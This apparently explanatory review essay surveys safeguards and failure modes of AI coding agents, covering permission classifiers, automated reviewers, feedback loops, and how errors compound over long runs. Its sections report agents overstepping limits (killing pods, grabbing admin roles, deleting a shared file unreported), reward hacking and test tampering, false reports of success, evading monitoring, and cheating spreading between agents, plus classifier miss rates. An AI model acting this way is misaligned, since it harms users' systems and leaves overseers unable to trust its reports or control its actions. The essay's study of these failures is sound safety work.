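### How many dangerous actions get through

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Anthropic then tested it on 52 real overeager actions, collected from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed 17% of these, though with so few cases the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside.

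The second stage accounts for much of the 17% miss rate. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in exchange for far fewer false alarms. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

The risk from a classifier's misses also depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous. If misses were independent, an agent that made four dangerous attempts in a run would get at least one past a classifier with a 17% miss rate about half the time. If it made one such attempt every hundred runs, one would get through about every 600 runs. The limit on repeated blocks reduces the risk from repeated attempts, because a run with many of them is usually referred to a person.

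Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared a set of attacks that had succeeded, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it on those attacks and on a second set that Anthropic never had access to. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the second set are better evidence, because Anthropic had not worked from those attacks. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

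Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for how much harm it contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a production database or worse, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. People chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic's controlled trial with 1,053 paid testers avoids that problem, and in it auto mode blocked many more dangerous commands than the human reviewers did.

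Anthropic describes three incidents in which the classifier stopped its own employees' agents:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, or groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors.
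- When a user asked for read-only access to billing, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account.

In each case, Claude then found a safer path or consulted the user. The second incident is especially good evidence for automatic review because it happened far into a long run, when a person was least likely to be reading each command.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. The two companies used different test cases, so we can't tell which system is safer by comparing the 9.7% that Auto-review missed with the 17% that auto mode missed.

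### When the user's permission is ambiguous

Developers themselves describe when these reviewers are weakest. In its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or if the classifier lacked context about the environment. In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the case of ambiguous intent in *Measuring the Permission Gate*.

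The researchers wrote 128 requests to clean up branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Fixed rules determined the intended targets, but the wording ranged from an exact name to a vague hint. There were always similar-looking targets nearby that the agent had to leave alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in auto mode, in isolated containers. Another model then judged each of the 253 actions that changed something, and its labels agreed with a human's in 44 of 50 sampled cases.

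Of 142 unsafe actions, 115 went ahead, a miss rate of 81.0%. This was partly because the classifier never receives file edits inside the project, which made up 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%). Anthropic exempts these edits because version control can reverse them, but in these tests the project files also recorded the state of live jobs and services. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did review, and it blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

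Overall, the agent safely completed 32.8% of tasks in auto mode, up from 29.7% with no permission checks. All of the improvement came from restarting services, where the share rose from 43.8% to 59.4%. The share did not change for cleaning up branches or cancelling jobs, and it fell from 21.9% to 18.8% for deleting stored files.

Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their 81.0% with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose cases on the edge of what the user had authorised. They also used one model and simulated systems, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Even so, the requests resemble ordinary ones, and they expose a weakness in the case for handing over permission decisions. A person asked whether to delete a branch may know whose it is, but the classifier has only what the user has typed. If the instruction is vague, both the agent and the classifier have to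 guess what the user authorised.

Giving the reviewer better evidence may help with part of the problem. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) examined commands that did what the user had requested but also had other effects. In one case, a deployment tool also overwrote a source file. In another, a database update also dropped three tables. Auto mode, running with another company's model as its classifier, allowed both. The paper's alternative first runs each command in a sandbox and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. This reviewer blocked both commands, and the agent then completed the work without the damage. The reports had a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, and a typical decision took 3.2 seconds, about as long as without them. With a report, the reviewer doesn't have to guess what a command will do, though it still can't tell from the report whose branch is affected.

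### Judgement or fixed limits

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI tools, responded to auto mode's launch in March by saying coding agents should run in a sandbox by default. A sandbox applies the same limits to files and network connections every time, whereas a model's verdict can vary with wording and context. In July, after a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the deletions happened most often when people ran Codex with full access and neither a sandbox nor Auto-review (quoted in Willison, 2026). This fits Willison's advice, but it doesn't separate the effect of the sandbox from that of the reviewer.

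By August, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial. Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the company's broader security claims and, in the meantime, planned to concentrate on running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

The developers accept that other protection is needed. Anthropic said in March that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review such changes themselves. Trębacz and colleagues write that testers had misled Auto-review into approving commands, and the paper doesn't expect systems like it to provide firm guarantees. It also doesn't present Auto-review as a defence against a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions, since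 such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, where nothing reviews its actions.

If a sandbox contains no live data and no credentials, a mistaken approval inside it does little harm, and the reviewer has to be right only about the few actions that reach outside it. But many useful tasks require actions outside the sandbox, such as deploying a program or changing a shared database. For those, someone still has to decide whether a model's judgement is good enough.

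### Agents that review finished work

Permission reviewers decide whether an action may run, not whether the resulting code is good. To check the code itself, OpenAI has a separate reviewer that reads proposed changes, explores the rest of the code base and runs code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that this reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Those comments led to a code change 46% of the time, compared with 53% for comments on code written by people.

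So the reviewer often finds something worth fixing, even in work by the same underlying model. But when the researchers limited how much computation it could use, it found fewer of the known bugs in Codex's code than in human code. They had also tuned it to raise few false alarms, even though it would then miss more bugs, because developers ignore a reviewer that is often wrong. They warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

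*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare practice whose operator relied on automatic reviewers for almost everything technical. She had no formal training in software engineering and used coding agents to build a system for scheduling, payroll and note-taking. She couldn't have written the code herself, so checking it line by line wasn't realistic.

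In one workflow, one agent wrote each change and another reviewed it without access to the first agent's conversation. The operator tried the result in a private copy of the system before approving its release. For hard decisions, she could put the same question to models from several companies, which answered independently. Because a test can pass without checking anything useful, the workflow also recreated old faults and confirmed that the tests failed.

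After the system had been running for some time, the researchers compared its accumulated checks with four outside lists of security risks and legal requirements that nobody had consulted when creating the checks. The checks covered 69 of the 84 relevant items (82.1%). That is impressive for an operator without training, but covering a list doesn't make the system secure, and the models may well have learned from these public lists.

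The failures were mostly in things the operator couldn't try herself, and the monitoring looked normal even when it had failed. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so checks that never ran were left out of the total.

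The most damaging failure came from a monitor with the power to act. It misclassified legitimate long-running work as a fault and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations. When a reviewer wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually has to retry only once, but an automatic repair based on the same kind of mistake can break something that was working.

The study covers one operator and one system and has no comparison group, so it can't establish whether the workflow led to fewer defects than ordinary development. The reviewing agent started with a fresh context, so it didn't inherit the writing agent's reasoning, but both came from the same family of models and may overlook the same kind of error. The operator still made the final decision on what went live, and the agents never had access to patients' data, so the automatic checks were not the only safeguards.

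## The case that a loop without people can steer toward the wrong target

Feedback makes a system better at reaching whatever outcome it measures, even if nobody wanted that outcome. The faulty monitor in Ferris and Bonilla's healthcare practice had a working feedback loop, but faster feedback would only have made it disrupt legitimate work more often. Some writers on AI safety worry about this kind of failure on a much larger scale.

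### Why Worley calls closed-loop AI dangerous

In *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, Gordon Worley calls an AI closed-loop if it acts on its own results, and considers such an AI dangerous because it can optimise without a person. Control textbooks treat closing the loop as useful, because it lets a thermostat adjust when someone opens a window.

Worley imagines two machines that make paperclips. The open-loop machine follows its plan, and if it makes too few, somebody has to improve it, which gives them a chance to ask whether more paperclips are a good idea. The closed-loop machine measures its own output and improves itself, so nobody gets that chance.

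Worley's definition is close to the textbook one, but it covers only the AI, not the person using it. A chatbot without memory is more or less open-loop in this sense, even though its user closes a loop by responding to its output. A coding agent that reads its test results is closed-loop. Worley fears closed-loop AI that no person is correcting.

Worley proposes a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, especially AIs that improve themselves or train other AIs, and guesses that this might make people 20% safer. Worley also concedes several problems. Two open-loop systems can form a closed loop together, and a language model whose weights never change can still use its memory to change what it does. Coding agents do this, so a broad reading of the proposal would stop an unattended agent from fixing its own compiler errors.

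One commenter objects that industry has used neural networks in closed-loop controllers since the mid-1990s. Self-driving cars and advanced heating systems are closed-loop too. Engineers make them safe by limiting how far, how fast and in which direction the controller can move each setting.

This is a good answer to the claim that closed loops are dangerous in themselves, but it only partly applies to coding agents. An agent with write access to a project can edit the tests that measure its work, whereas a heating controller can't rewrite its thermometer. A sandbox limits where the agent can act, but the tests are often inside it. To match the engineers' caps, a developer would also have to make the tests read-only.

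Another reader says that a closed-loop system must receive some evaluation of its output against an objective, so a chatbot that only rereads its earlier answers doesn't qualify. If that is right, the danger depends on what the evaluation measures.

A third objection is that the proposal is a non-starter because it achieves safety by crippling the AI. Worley accepts that it would reduce capabilities, but defends it as something a government might choose deliberately. In coding, the loss would be large, because an agent that can't respond to a failed test leaves more broken code for people to fix.

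### Feedback that hides problems

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) explains how feedback can make matters worse. In its example, a software executive worried about errors pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the program fail silently instead of reporting errors. The dashboard improves, but customers have the same problems as before, and over time more problems go undetected. Engineers normally improve a design by seeing what goes wrong and trying again, but here they can no longer see what goes wrong.

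The incentives favour silent failure even if nobody intends to deceive. The fallbacks that Ronacher complains about can also cause silent failure, when they keep a crash out of the log but leave the malformed data in place.

Wentworth is mainly concerned with AI that could cause human extinction, and considers the objection that real organisations routinely reward people for hiding problems without killing everyone. Wentworth replies that twentieth-century technology was too weak to kill everyone. The objection is more persuasive for ordinary software, where customers complain and developers can usually repair the damage. It is less persuasive when the first visible sign of a problem is the disaster, as when someone needs a backup and finds it unusable.

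### The gap between the measure and the goal

A little algebra makes the argument exact. Let g be how well the work meets the person's goal, and m the score that the tests give it, both out of 100. The measurement gap b is the difference between them:

m = g + b

Suppose an agent's first draft scores 60 but deserves 50, so the gap is 10. At each step, the agent removes a fraction k of the distance between its score and 100:

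m(t+1) = m(t) + k · (100 − m(t))

The remaining distance after t steps is 40 · (1 − k)^t. It falls to about 0.04 in ten steps with k = 0.5, and in three steps with k = 0.9, a much tighter loop. If the gap stays at 10, the feedback raises the true quality g from 50 to 90 in both cases. Tightening the loop cannot recover the last ten points, because the agent already has a perfect score.

The result is worse if the agent can widen the gap. Suppose some share of every gain in the score comes from widening the gap and the rest from real work.

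| Share of gains from widening the gap | Final score | True quality | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| A quarter | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The score is the same in every row, so nobody could tell them apart from the test results.

Suppose a shop's checkout program should take 10% off orders over £100. One of the program's ten tests checks that a £120 order costs £108, but the program charges £120. A developer tells an agent to make the tests pass, and the agent has at least four ways to do it.

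| What the agent does | Tests passed | Price of a £120 order | Price of a £150 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the discount rule | 10 of 10 | £108 | £135 |
| Returns £108 whenever an order comes to £120 | 10 of 10 | £108 | £150 |
| Changes the test to expect £120 | 10 of 10 | £120 | £150 |
| Deletes the test | 9 of 9 | £120 | £150 |

Only the first does what the developer wanted. The pressure to take one of the others is greatest when honest work can't reach the target. If the test's author had mistyped the expected price as £110, no correct program would pass, and the agent would have to report the error or cheat.

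### How often agents cheat

Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines this as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models do this on ordinary tasks, with rates averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the range across models.

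| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan also counts behavior other than tampering with tests. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the table mean little, but the difference between 4% and 50% is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

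The rates also depend heavily on the task. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five frontier models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it.

For everyday coding, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* is better evidence because it covers 8,600 real sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them and evaded monitoring in about as many. Some reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then quietly disabled them anyway. If the 2% rate held, a developer who ran 50 sessions a week would get about one false report of success a week.

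*Your AIs don't do what you want*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified public reports of agents misbehaving, of which 217 involve reward hacking and 45 involve test tampering. These reports can't be used to estimate how often agents cheat, because people can report only the cheating they notice and rarely post about runs in which nothing went wrong.

### How cheating spreads between agents

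Developers increasingly run several agents on one project, and each can read what the others have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when one of them cheats. Every programming problem had a visible test with a wrong expected answer, like the mistyped price, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish.

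When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of their members' code, in which software marked anything that passed the visible tests as accepted. The cheating rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% among those that saw only honest work.

Agents could cheat even before there was any cheat to copy, and they were much more likely to do so when they knew that the visible tests decided the outcome. When the instructions said that code passing those tests counts as accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record did.

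An automatic reviewer helped less than one might expect. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission, but that any working cheat, even a rejected one, also shows agents how to cheat. A reviewer can therefore correctly reject a cheat and still leave the code where other agents will see it. Removing rejected code from the record might solve this, but Vaid has not tested it.

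Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early enough. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't mark the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% when it did.

These numbers don't predict how often agents will cheat in ordinary projects, where most tests can be passed honestly. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Cheating also didn't always continue from one problem to the next. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

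Something similar has happened without a planted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents proving theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One agent found that redefining a theorem's symbols made an unproven conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The grader accepted the result, and the system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. Other agents found the fraudulent proofs there while looking for good techniques, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

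Outside controlled experiments, it is harder to tell how much the spread itself contributes. Faisal reports that in a July 2026 incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool a benchmark's scorer. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring how to cheat. The board may therefore have attracted cheating agents more than it led honest agents to cheat.

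### Can developers narrow the gap?

The obvious reply to Worley and Wentworth is that some models hardly cheat, so letting an agent act on its own test results does not inevitably lead to cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in 0.8% of runs, and the rate for Anthropic's models fell from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. A team that chooses its model carefully can avoid most of the problem today.

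Penalising the cheats a monitor detects during training repeats the software executive's mistake, because the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) tests an alternative that confines what a model learns from detected cheats to a separate set of parameters, then removes those parameters after training. This could prevent even cheats the monitors couldn't detect, though so far only in small models with simple monitors.

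But a cheating rate measures only the part of the gap that the agent creates by cheating. In the algebra above, an honest agent still finishes ten points short of what the person wanted. The agent that removed the search box to make a page faster didn't need to change any tests. Honesty alone won't reduce the rest of the gap, but better models can reduce it by guessing more accurately what people want or by asking them.

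### What a person's correction adds

Another test, checking that a £150 order costs £135 after the discount, would expose all three shortcuts, as long as the agent couldn't edit it. Vaid recommends hidden tests for this reason. But somebody has to think of each test beforehand, and adding tests only gives the agent a longer list to work towards.

A person can object to something nobody had thought to measure. The shop's owner might try the repaired checkout, notice that the discount also applies to gift cards, and say that it shouldn't. That correction changes the target, and the agent can then write a test for it so the owner doesn't have to repeat it.

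The owner can also misjudge the work. Their impression of it is p = g + d, where g is the true quality and d is the error from whatever they overlook or misjudge. If they use the checkout themselves, d might be 3 instead of 10, and their corrections could bring the true quality to 97. If they look only at the test results, d equals b, the error in the test score, and their approval adds nothing. A human in the loop therefore helps only to the extent that they look at something other than the score, and even then they may miss a weakened test in a long list of changes.

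A system can also learn to exploit the human judgement it is measured by. Wentworth makes this criticism of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. People consistently miss some kinds of fault, so the training favours outputs with those faults. A developer's few corrections in an afternoon put far less pressure on an agent than a training run does, but the agent may already have learned from such ratings what people tend to miss.

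People also can't correct a problem they don't know to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, builds it and finds it works as promised, but never asks whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. The shop's owner could likewise test every price at the checkout and still approve a program that also saves customers' card numbers in an unprotected file.

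## Do errors add up over a long run, or does the agent repair them?

When nobody corrects a mistake, its importance depends on how it affects the rest of the run. The best-known argument that long runs must fail is based on multiplying the probabilities of success at each step. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. A 100-step run would then succeed 37% of the time if the agent gets each step right with 99% probability, and 90% of the time if that probability is 99.9%.

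Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument in a March 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". His steps were single tokens, the word fragments a language model produces one at a time. *PARC* (Orimo, Kurata et al., 2025) applies the same arithmetic to the steps of a coding agent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) states the argument's two assumptions, that every step has the same chance of error whatever came before and that the model never corrects itself.

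The second assumption is easy to relax. Suppose the agent, or something in its machine loop, catches and fixes a fraction c of its errors before they do harm. A step then goes wrong for good with probability (1 − p)(1 − c), and the effective success rate per step becomes

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)

With p = 0.99 and c = 0.9, p′ is 0.999, and the run of 100 steps is back to 90%.

| Share of errors repaired (p = 0.99) | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Run length with 50% success |
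|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% | 138 steps |
| 90% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

An agent that fixes nine in ten of its errors can complete a run about ten times as long at the same success rate, though the errors it misses still limit the length. The argument that errors add up is therefore only as strong as the estimate of c, the fraction of errors the agent repairs, which may differ greatly between syntax errors and misread instructions.

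### When a mistake leads somewhere unfamiliar

The first assumption can fail in the other direction, if one mistake makes the next more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analyzed the worst case for a program that learns to act by copying a teacher. Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the teacher visited. Its first mistake may take it to a situation the teacher never visited, where it has no example to copy, so it may make a mistake at every remaining step.

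A mistake at step t of a T-step run can spoil up to T − t later steps, so total errors can grow with the square of the run's length. Ross and Bagnell's upper bound on the number of extra errors is T²ε, where ε is the error rate per step. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 100, which means every step could be wrong.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011), the learner acts, the teacher marks the right action in the situations the learner reached, and the learner trains again on the enlarged dataset. The main term of the bound becomes uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover from any mistake within three steps, the bound for the same run is about 3 instead of 100. If the teacher can't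 recover from some mistakes, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic in T again.

Only part of this carries over to coding agents. They don't copy a teacher's action at each step, and most tasks have many correct solutions. Developers train models by reinforcement learning on the models' own attempts, so the models get practice in situations their mistakes created. But practice alone may not be enough. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. Rewarding it only for finishing left its success rate at 31.2%, about where it started. When they also rewarded it for choosing actions the simulation could carry out, its success rate rose to 41.2%.

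The bounds are also worst cases, so they can't predict how fast a real agent's errors will grow. The term u is useful because it separates how often an agent errs from how hard an error is to undo. A chat user's corrections have the same advantage as the 2011 method, since they respond to situations the AI has actually reached. But they usually change only the current work, not the model, so the user may have to repeat them in the next session.

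### Do agents have a half-life?

If every step carries the same risk, success should fall predictably as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, provides data for testing this. METR rated tasks by how long they take a person, and defined an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

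In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents face a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. The success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Under this model, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR had found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so agents were less reliable on short tasks than a constant risk would suggest.

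In February 2026, Ord changed his mind. A new analysis of METR's data had added a second parameter, k, so that an agent with a 50% horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1, this is the half-life model. With k below 1, the risk declines as the task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans. The choice of k matters most when high reliability is required, as the formula shows for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

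| Success rate | Longest task with constant risk (k = 1) | Longest task with declining risk (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 10% | 33 hours | 74 hours |

Ord cautions that METR's own curve fits slightly better than this one, and that the time horizons the two curves give for 99% reliability differ about twentyfold. The length of task that agents can complete this reliably is therefore close to unknown.

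A declining risk of failure would be good news about repair, because an agent that got through the start of a task would seldom fail later. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that these curves can't show whether risk declines within a task. Suppose the failure rate is constant at 0.1 per hour for half of all tasks and 1 per hour for the other half. At the start, the average rate is 0.55. After three hours, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, and the average rate among the runs still going is about 0.16. The risk seems to fall even though it is constant within every task.

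Repeated attempts at the same task help separate the two explanations. If an agent always solves some hour-long tasks and never solves others, the tasks differ in difficulty, but if it solves each of them half the time, chance within the run matters more. Zhao applied this idea to METR's repeated runs and found no statistical evidence that the risk of failure declines within a task. The risk appeared to rise for the five strongest models in the older of METR's two data releases and, in the newer one, for three of the five strong models with enough data from separate batches of runs.

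But this reading assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, and Zhao found that the equivalent assumption can fail. Qwen3-8B worked through chains of simple sums, reasoning before it answered. It got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but only 573 when the same 24 steps began a 48-step chain. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop.

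When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate fell back to that of a short task. In real work, someone or something would first have to find the correct value. The sums are also far simpler than software work, so the effect won't be the same size there. Still, METR's curves don't show whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a run goes on.

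### Do models copy their own mistakes?

The risk of error may rise over a long run because an agent's earlier errors stay in its context, the text it reads before each step. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task in which only execution could go wrong. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best of those tested across sizes, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

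The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers was wrong. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Much larger models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after 100 turns with a clean history, but they also got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to models being trained to continue text, so that a model tends to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

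The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Most coding agents now use reasoning models, so this form of compounding may mostly affect older systems. But a running total is an unusual task because the model can work out each update without trusting its earlier judgement, while a coding agent has to rely on what it did before.

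Past errors make an agent more likely to fail, but the effect is much smaller than the correlation in ordinary runs suggests. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of ALFWorld runs with no failed actions in the record, and in only 6.7% of those where failed actions made up at least 40% of it, but hard tasks cause both errors and failure. To isolate the effect of the record, *The Cost of Failure* restarted runs from the same point and inserted extra text. Three failed actions with their error messages lowered success by 8.2 to 8.8 percentage points, while neutral text of the same length lowered it by 5.6 to 5.9 points. Across all settings, the errors lowered success by only 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did.

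In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They froze 319 runs in which an agent had saved a wrong value. They then changed the record of what had happened, let one of the two models continue, and measured how many of the next few values it got right.

| Change to the record | Next values correct |
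|---|---|
| None, apart from filler text | 50% |
| A note with no useful content | 51% |
| A truthful note about the error, with the correct value | 66% |
| A false entry showing that the agent had already saved the correct value | 44% |

The false entry hurt performance, even though it contained the right answer, because it didn't match the actual state of the work. If the models were only copying what they read, it should have helped. The models were continuing another model's run, so they may have treated the record differently from their own. Even so, the result suggests that deleting an agent's mistakes from its context is the wrong remedy when the mistakes are still in the files.

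Agents also produce false records on their own. In the original runs, they declared 1,074 tasks finished, but 393 of these still had a wrong value that the agent's own record showed as successfully saved. A harness that summarises a long run and keeps only "value saved" would pass the error on as fact.

### Defects that later work inherits

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) measures what happens when an agent keeps building on its own code. Its benchmark, FeatureArc, has 73 tasks from 53 real software projects. Each task follows one feature through two to ten stages, and the agent receives the next request only when it has finished the current one. In one example, the agent first adds a command that starts a job, then a second command that starts a job and waits for the result, then support for files.

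Hidden tests check the work after every stage, but the agent never learns the results, and nobody repairs a failed stage. A final set of tests checks the whole feature. Ten agents attempted every task.

| Agent | Passed the first stage | Passed the whole feature |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.1% | 37.0% |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 60.3% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.6% | 23.3% |
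| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.1% | 17.8% |
| All ten agents | 62.7% | 28.5% |

The multiplication argument predicts these results fairly well. Agents that had passed all earlier stages passed the next one 70.1% of the time. Without any repair, they would then complete a feature of average length, 3.6 stages, about 25% of the time, close to the 28.5% they achieved. On tasks with five or more stages, they succeeded in only 1.5% of runs.

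The formula fits because repair was rare. In the stages that followed a failure, agents did not notice the earlier error 94.9% of the time. They noticed it in 50 stages and fixed it in 34, so c is about 0.035 per stage. Of the 525 runs with a failed stage, 14 ended with a working feature.

The agents didn't get worse simply because the run was long. Among runs with no failures so far, the pass rate showed no downward trend from the second stage onwards. But after a failed stage, the new behaviour worked in only 22.6% of cases, compared with 70.2% after a successful one. Some of that gap could reflect harder tasks, but it was almost as large between agents on the same stage of the same task. The researchers traced 72.9% of failures after the first stage at least partly to defects the agent had left earlier.

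The agents' own tests gave little protection. Nearly three quarters of stages ended with those tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages also passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour. After a failed stage, that share was 24.5%. When an agent's last test failed, the agent usually dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present, and it checked this against the starting code in only 23 of 321 cases.

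FeatureArc deliberately withholds the existing tests and user complaints that real projects usually have, so it doesn't measure how much a simple "this doesn't work" would improve the results. Some failures also came from small mistakes. In 18.1% of the stages that failed the tests of new behaviour, the hidden tests didn't compile, often because the agent had used a different name from the one in the specification. Other 2026 benchmarks are gentler. SWE-STEPS, for example, gives the agent test results after each stage.

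Security flaws can also accumulate when no request depends on them. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, had a language model revise code repeatedly under four kinds of prompt, producing 400 samples. After five revisions, critical vulnerabilities had increased by 37.6%. Current models are much stronger, so the size of the increase is probably out of date. But stronger models can still accumulate flaws, because each revision can add one and an ordinary test suite doesn't prompt the model to remove it.

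### How often agents recover

Other evidence is more favourable to agents. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and runs on software and general computer tasks also had a label for every step.

| | Software engineering | Computer use in a terminal |
|---|---|---|
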